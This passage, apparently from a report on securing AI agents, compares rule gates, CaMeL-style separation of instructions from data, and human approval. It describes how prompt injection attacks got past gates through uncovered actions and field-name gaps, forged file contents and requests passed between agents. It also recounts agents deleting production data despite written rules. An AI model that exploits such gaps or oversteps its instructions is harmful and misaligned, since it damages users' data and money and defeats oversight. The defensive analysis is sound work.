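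Shi and colleagues then had a model propose new rules from observed failures. Three of the 26 proposals passed their tests, and adding them reduced violations to 31.1 percent without blocking anything in negotiations with ordinary buyers. Adding all 26 reduced violations slightly more, to 28.9 percent, but wrongly blocked a message in 13.3 percent of the ordinary negotiations. Untested rules can therefore cause considerable disruption for little extra protection, although the experiment was too small to measure that disruption precisely.

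### Harmful actions that the rules allow

The main objection to gates is that a harmful action can satisfy every rule. Shi and colleagues also tested a purchasing agent whose gate checked the budget and storage space. In 12 cases where an identical order was already on its way, the agent ordered again, and the gate allowed all 12 because each was within budget and would fit in storage. Adding one rule stopped all 12 without affecting 12 normal orders, but somebody had to see the failure before writing that rule.

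Small details of wording can leave similar gaps. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate on the banking tasks of AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents do office work, banking and travel bookings while some of what they read contains hostile instructions. The gate lowered the rate of successful attacks from 4.3 to 0.5 percent. The three attacks that still succeeded were password changes, which the gate's rules did not cover. The gate also looked for a field called "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool calls the field "recipients". The developers have since extended the list.

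Developers can instead make the gate refuse any action that no rule explicitly allows. If they overlook a type of action, the gate then refuses it rather than allowing a breach, but the agent can do less. In the same experiment, a filter that limited the agent to a preselected set of tools stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6 to 25.0 percent. *CT0* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a filter based on fixed text patterns. The filter blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 when unguarded.

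Some harms come from a sequence of actions. A rule applied to one call at a time can prevent an agent from closing an incident report without authorisation, but it cannot require that every opened report is eventually closed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such requirements before the agent acts. The model writes its whole plan as a program, which software converts into a finite set of states. The software then examines every path through those states. If a path breaks a requirement, the software reports that path and the model revises the plan. The conversion simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

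### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses the cause of prompt injection by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
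2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The address inherits the untrusted label because it came from the email.
4. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the recipient and the label. If the address is not one the user trusts, the software can refuse or ask the user.

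Hostile text in the email can affect the address that the second model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The labels are meant to catch a wrong address. Both guarantees concern untrusted data. If the planning model misunderstands the user and writes a program that deletes the wrong files, only a policy or a missing permission can prevent the deletion, because separation does not protect against this kind of error.

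CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in benchmarks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But with no attack, the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while two less restrictive systems each completed 59. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL's developers had reported a completion rate of 67 percent. The two runs used different models and adaptations, so the difference between their completion rates does not measure a decline.

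Much of the drop in task completion comes from planning in advance. CaMeL's planning model has to write a program for data it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read a search result before deciding what to do. Stronger models manage this better. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

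The researchers obtained these figures with the policies in step 4 switched off. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect of those policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 37.5 percent of tasks, about half as many as without them. Better planning would recover only part of this loss, because some tasks require what the policies prohibit. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay a bill using payment details from a file, which is untrusted data.

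Garby and colleagues built a system that lets the plan explicitly approve such data. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay whatever bill a file contained, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from cannot prevent this, because the user told the agent to trust the file, so someone would have to check whether the bill is genuine.

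Separation can also fail between agents. When Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent in a group with CaMeL, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted data into its request to another, and the receiving agent treated the whole request as trusted. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped these attacks too, but reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

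### Separate layers and shared causes

Engineers of hazardous plants have long kept protection separate from control. In a chemical plant, the control system holds temperature and pressure within their normal range. A separate protection system, with its own sensors, shuts the process down if either exceeds a limit. If both systems relied on the same sensor, a false reading could cause overheating and also prevent the shutdown.

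By the same reasoning, a gate for an agent should take its facts from a source the agent cannot alter, such as the payment records when the gate checks a refund. The agent also should not be able to edit the rules or use the gate's login. Shi and colleagues apply this principle to rules that a model proposes. These rules take effect only after testing and can never relax the fixed rules.

Adding layers of safeguards helps less when one event can disable several of them, a problem engineers call common-cause failure. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so having many of them gave little protection. Adding more safeguards of the same kind, like adding checkers with a common blind spot, does not remove the failures they share.

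Several of PocketOS's safeguards could fail for the same reason. Cursor's general rules and PocketOS's project rules both relied on the same model following written instructions, and Crane notes that they failed together. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume seemed to delete them too. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

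### Human approval

A person can judge questions that no rule anticipates, such as whether a bill looks genuine. But approval is an outside limit only if software holds the action until the person responds. Lemkin asked to see all proposed changes, but this approval procedure existed only as an instruction.

People who approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests. If 199 of 200 requests are harmless, someone who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time and rarely sees a reason to be more careful. Willison warns that users may say yes to everything, and gives the example of a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. People may also defer to the system because it is usually right or because its explanation sounds competent.

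Tallam and Miller propose asking for approval less often. They would let an agent read non-sensitive data after a basic check, and require a quick confirmation when it changes the user's own files based on untrusted data. Actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders, such as payments, would need approval with more than one proof of identity. The proposal comes from a security company, and Tallam and Miller do not test whether it keeps approvers attentive.

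An agent that mistakes a production database for a staging one will ask for permission to delete a staging database. Software should therefore build the approval request from the actual command and look up which system the command affects, so that the approver sees "production database" even if the agent has written "staging".

Developers can also reduce the number of decisions that have to be right the first time. If deletions take effect only after 48 hours, someone can still correct a mistaken one, provided that the agent cannot cancel the delay and somebody notices the mistake in time. A company can delay outgoing payments in the same way, though it then pays later, but it cannot recall confidential data once an outsider has read it.
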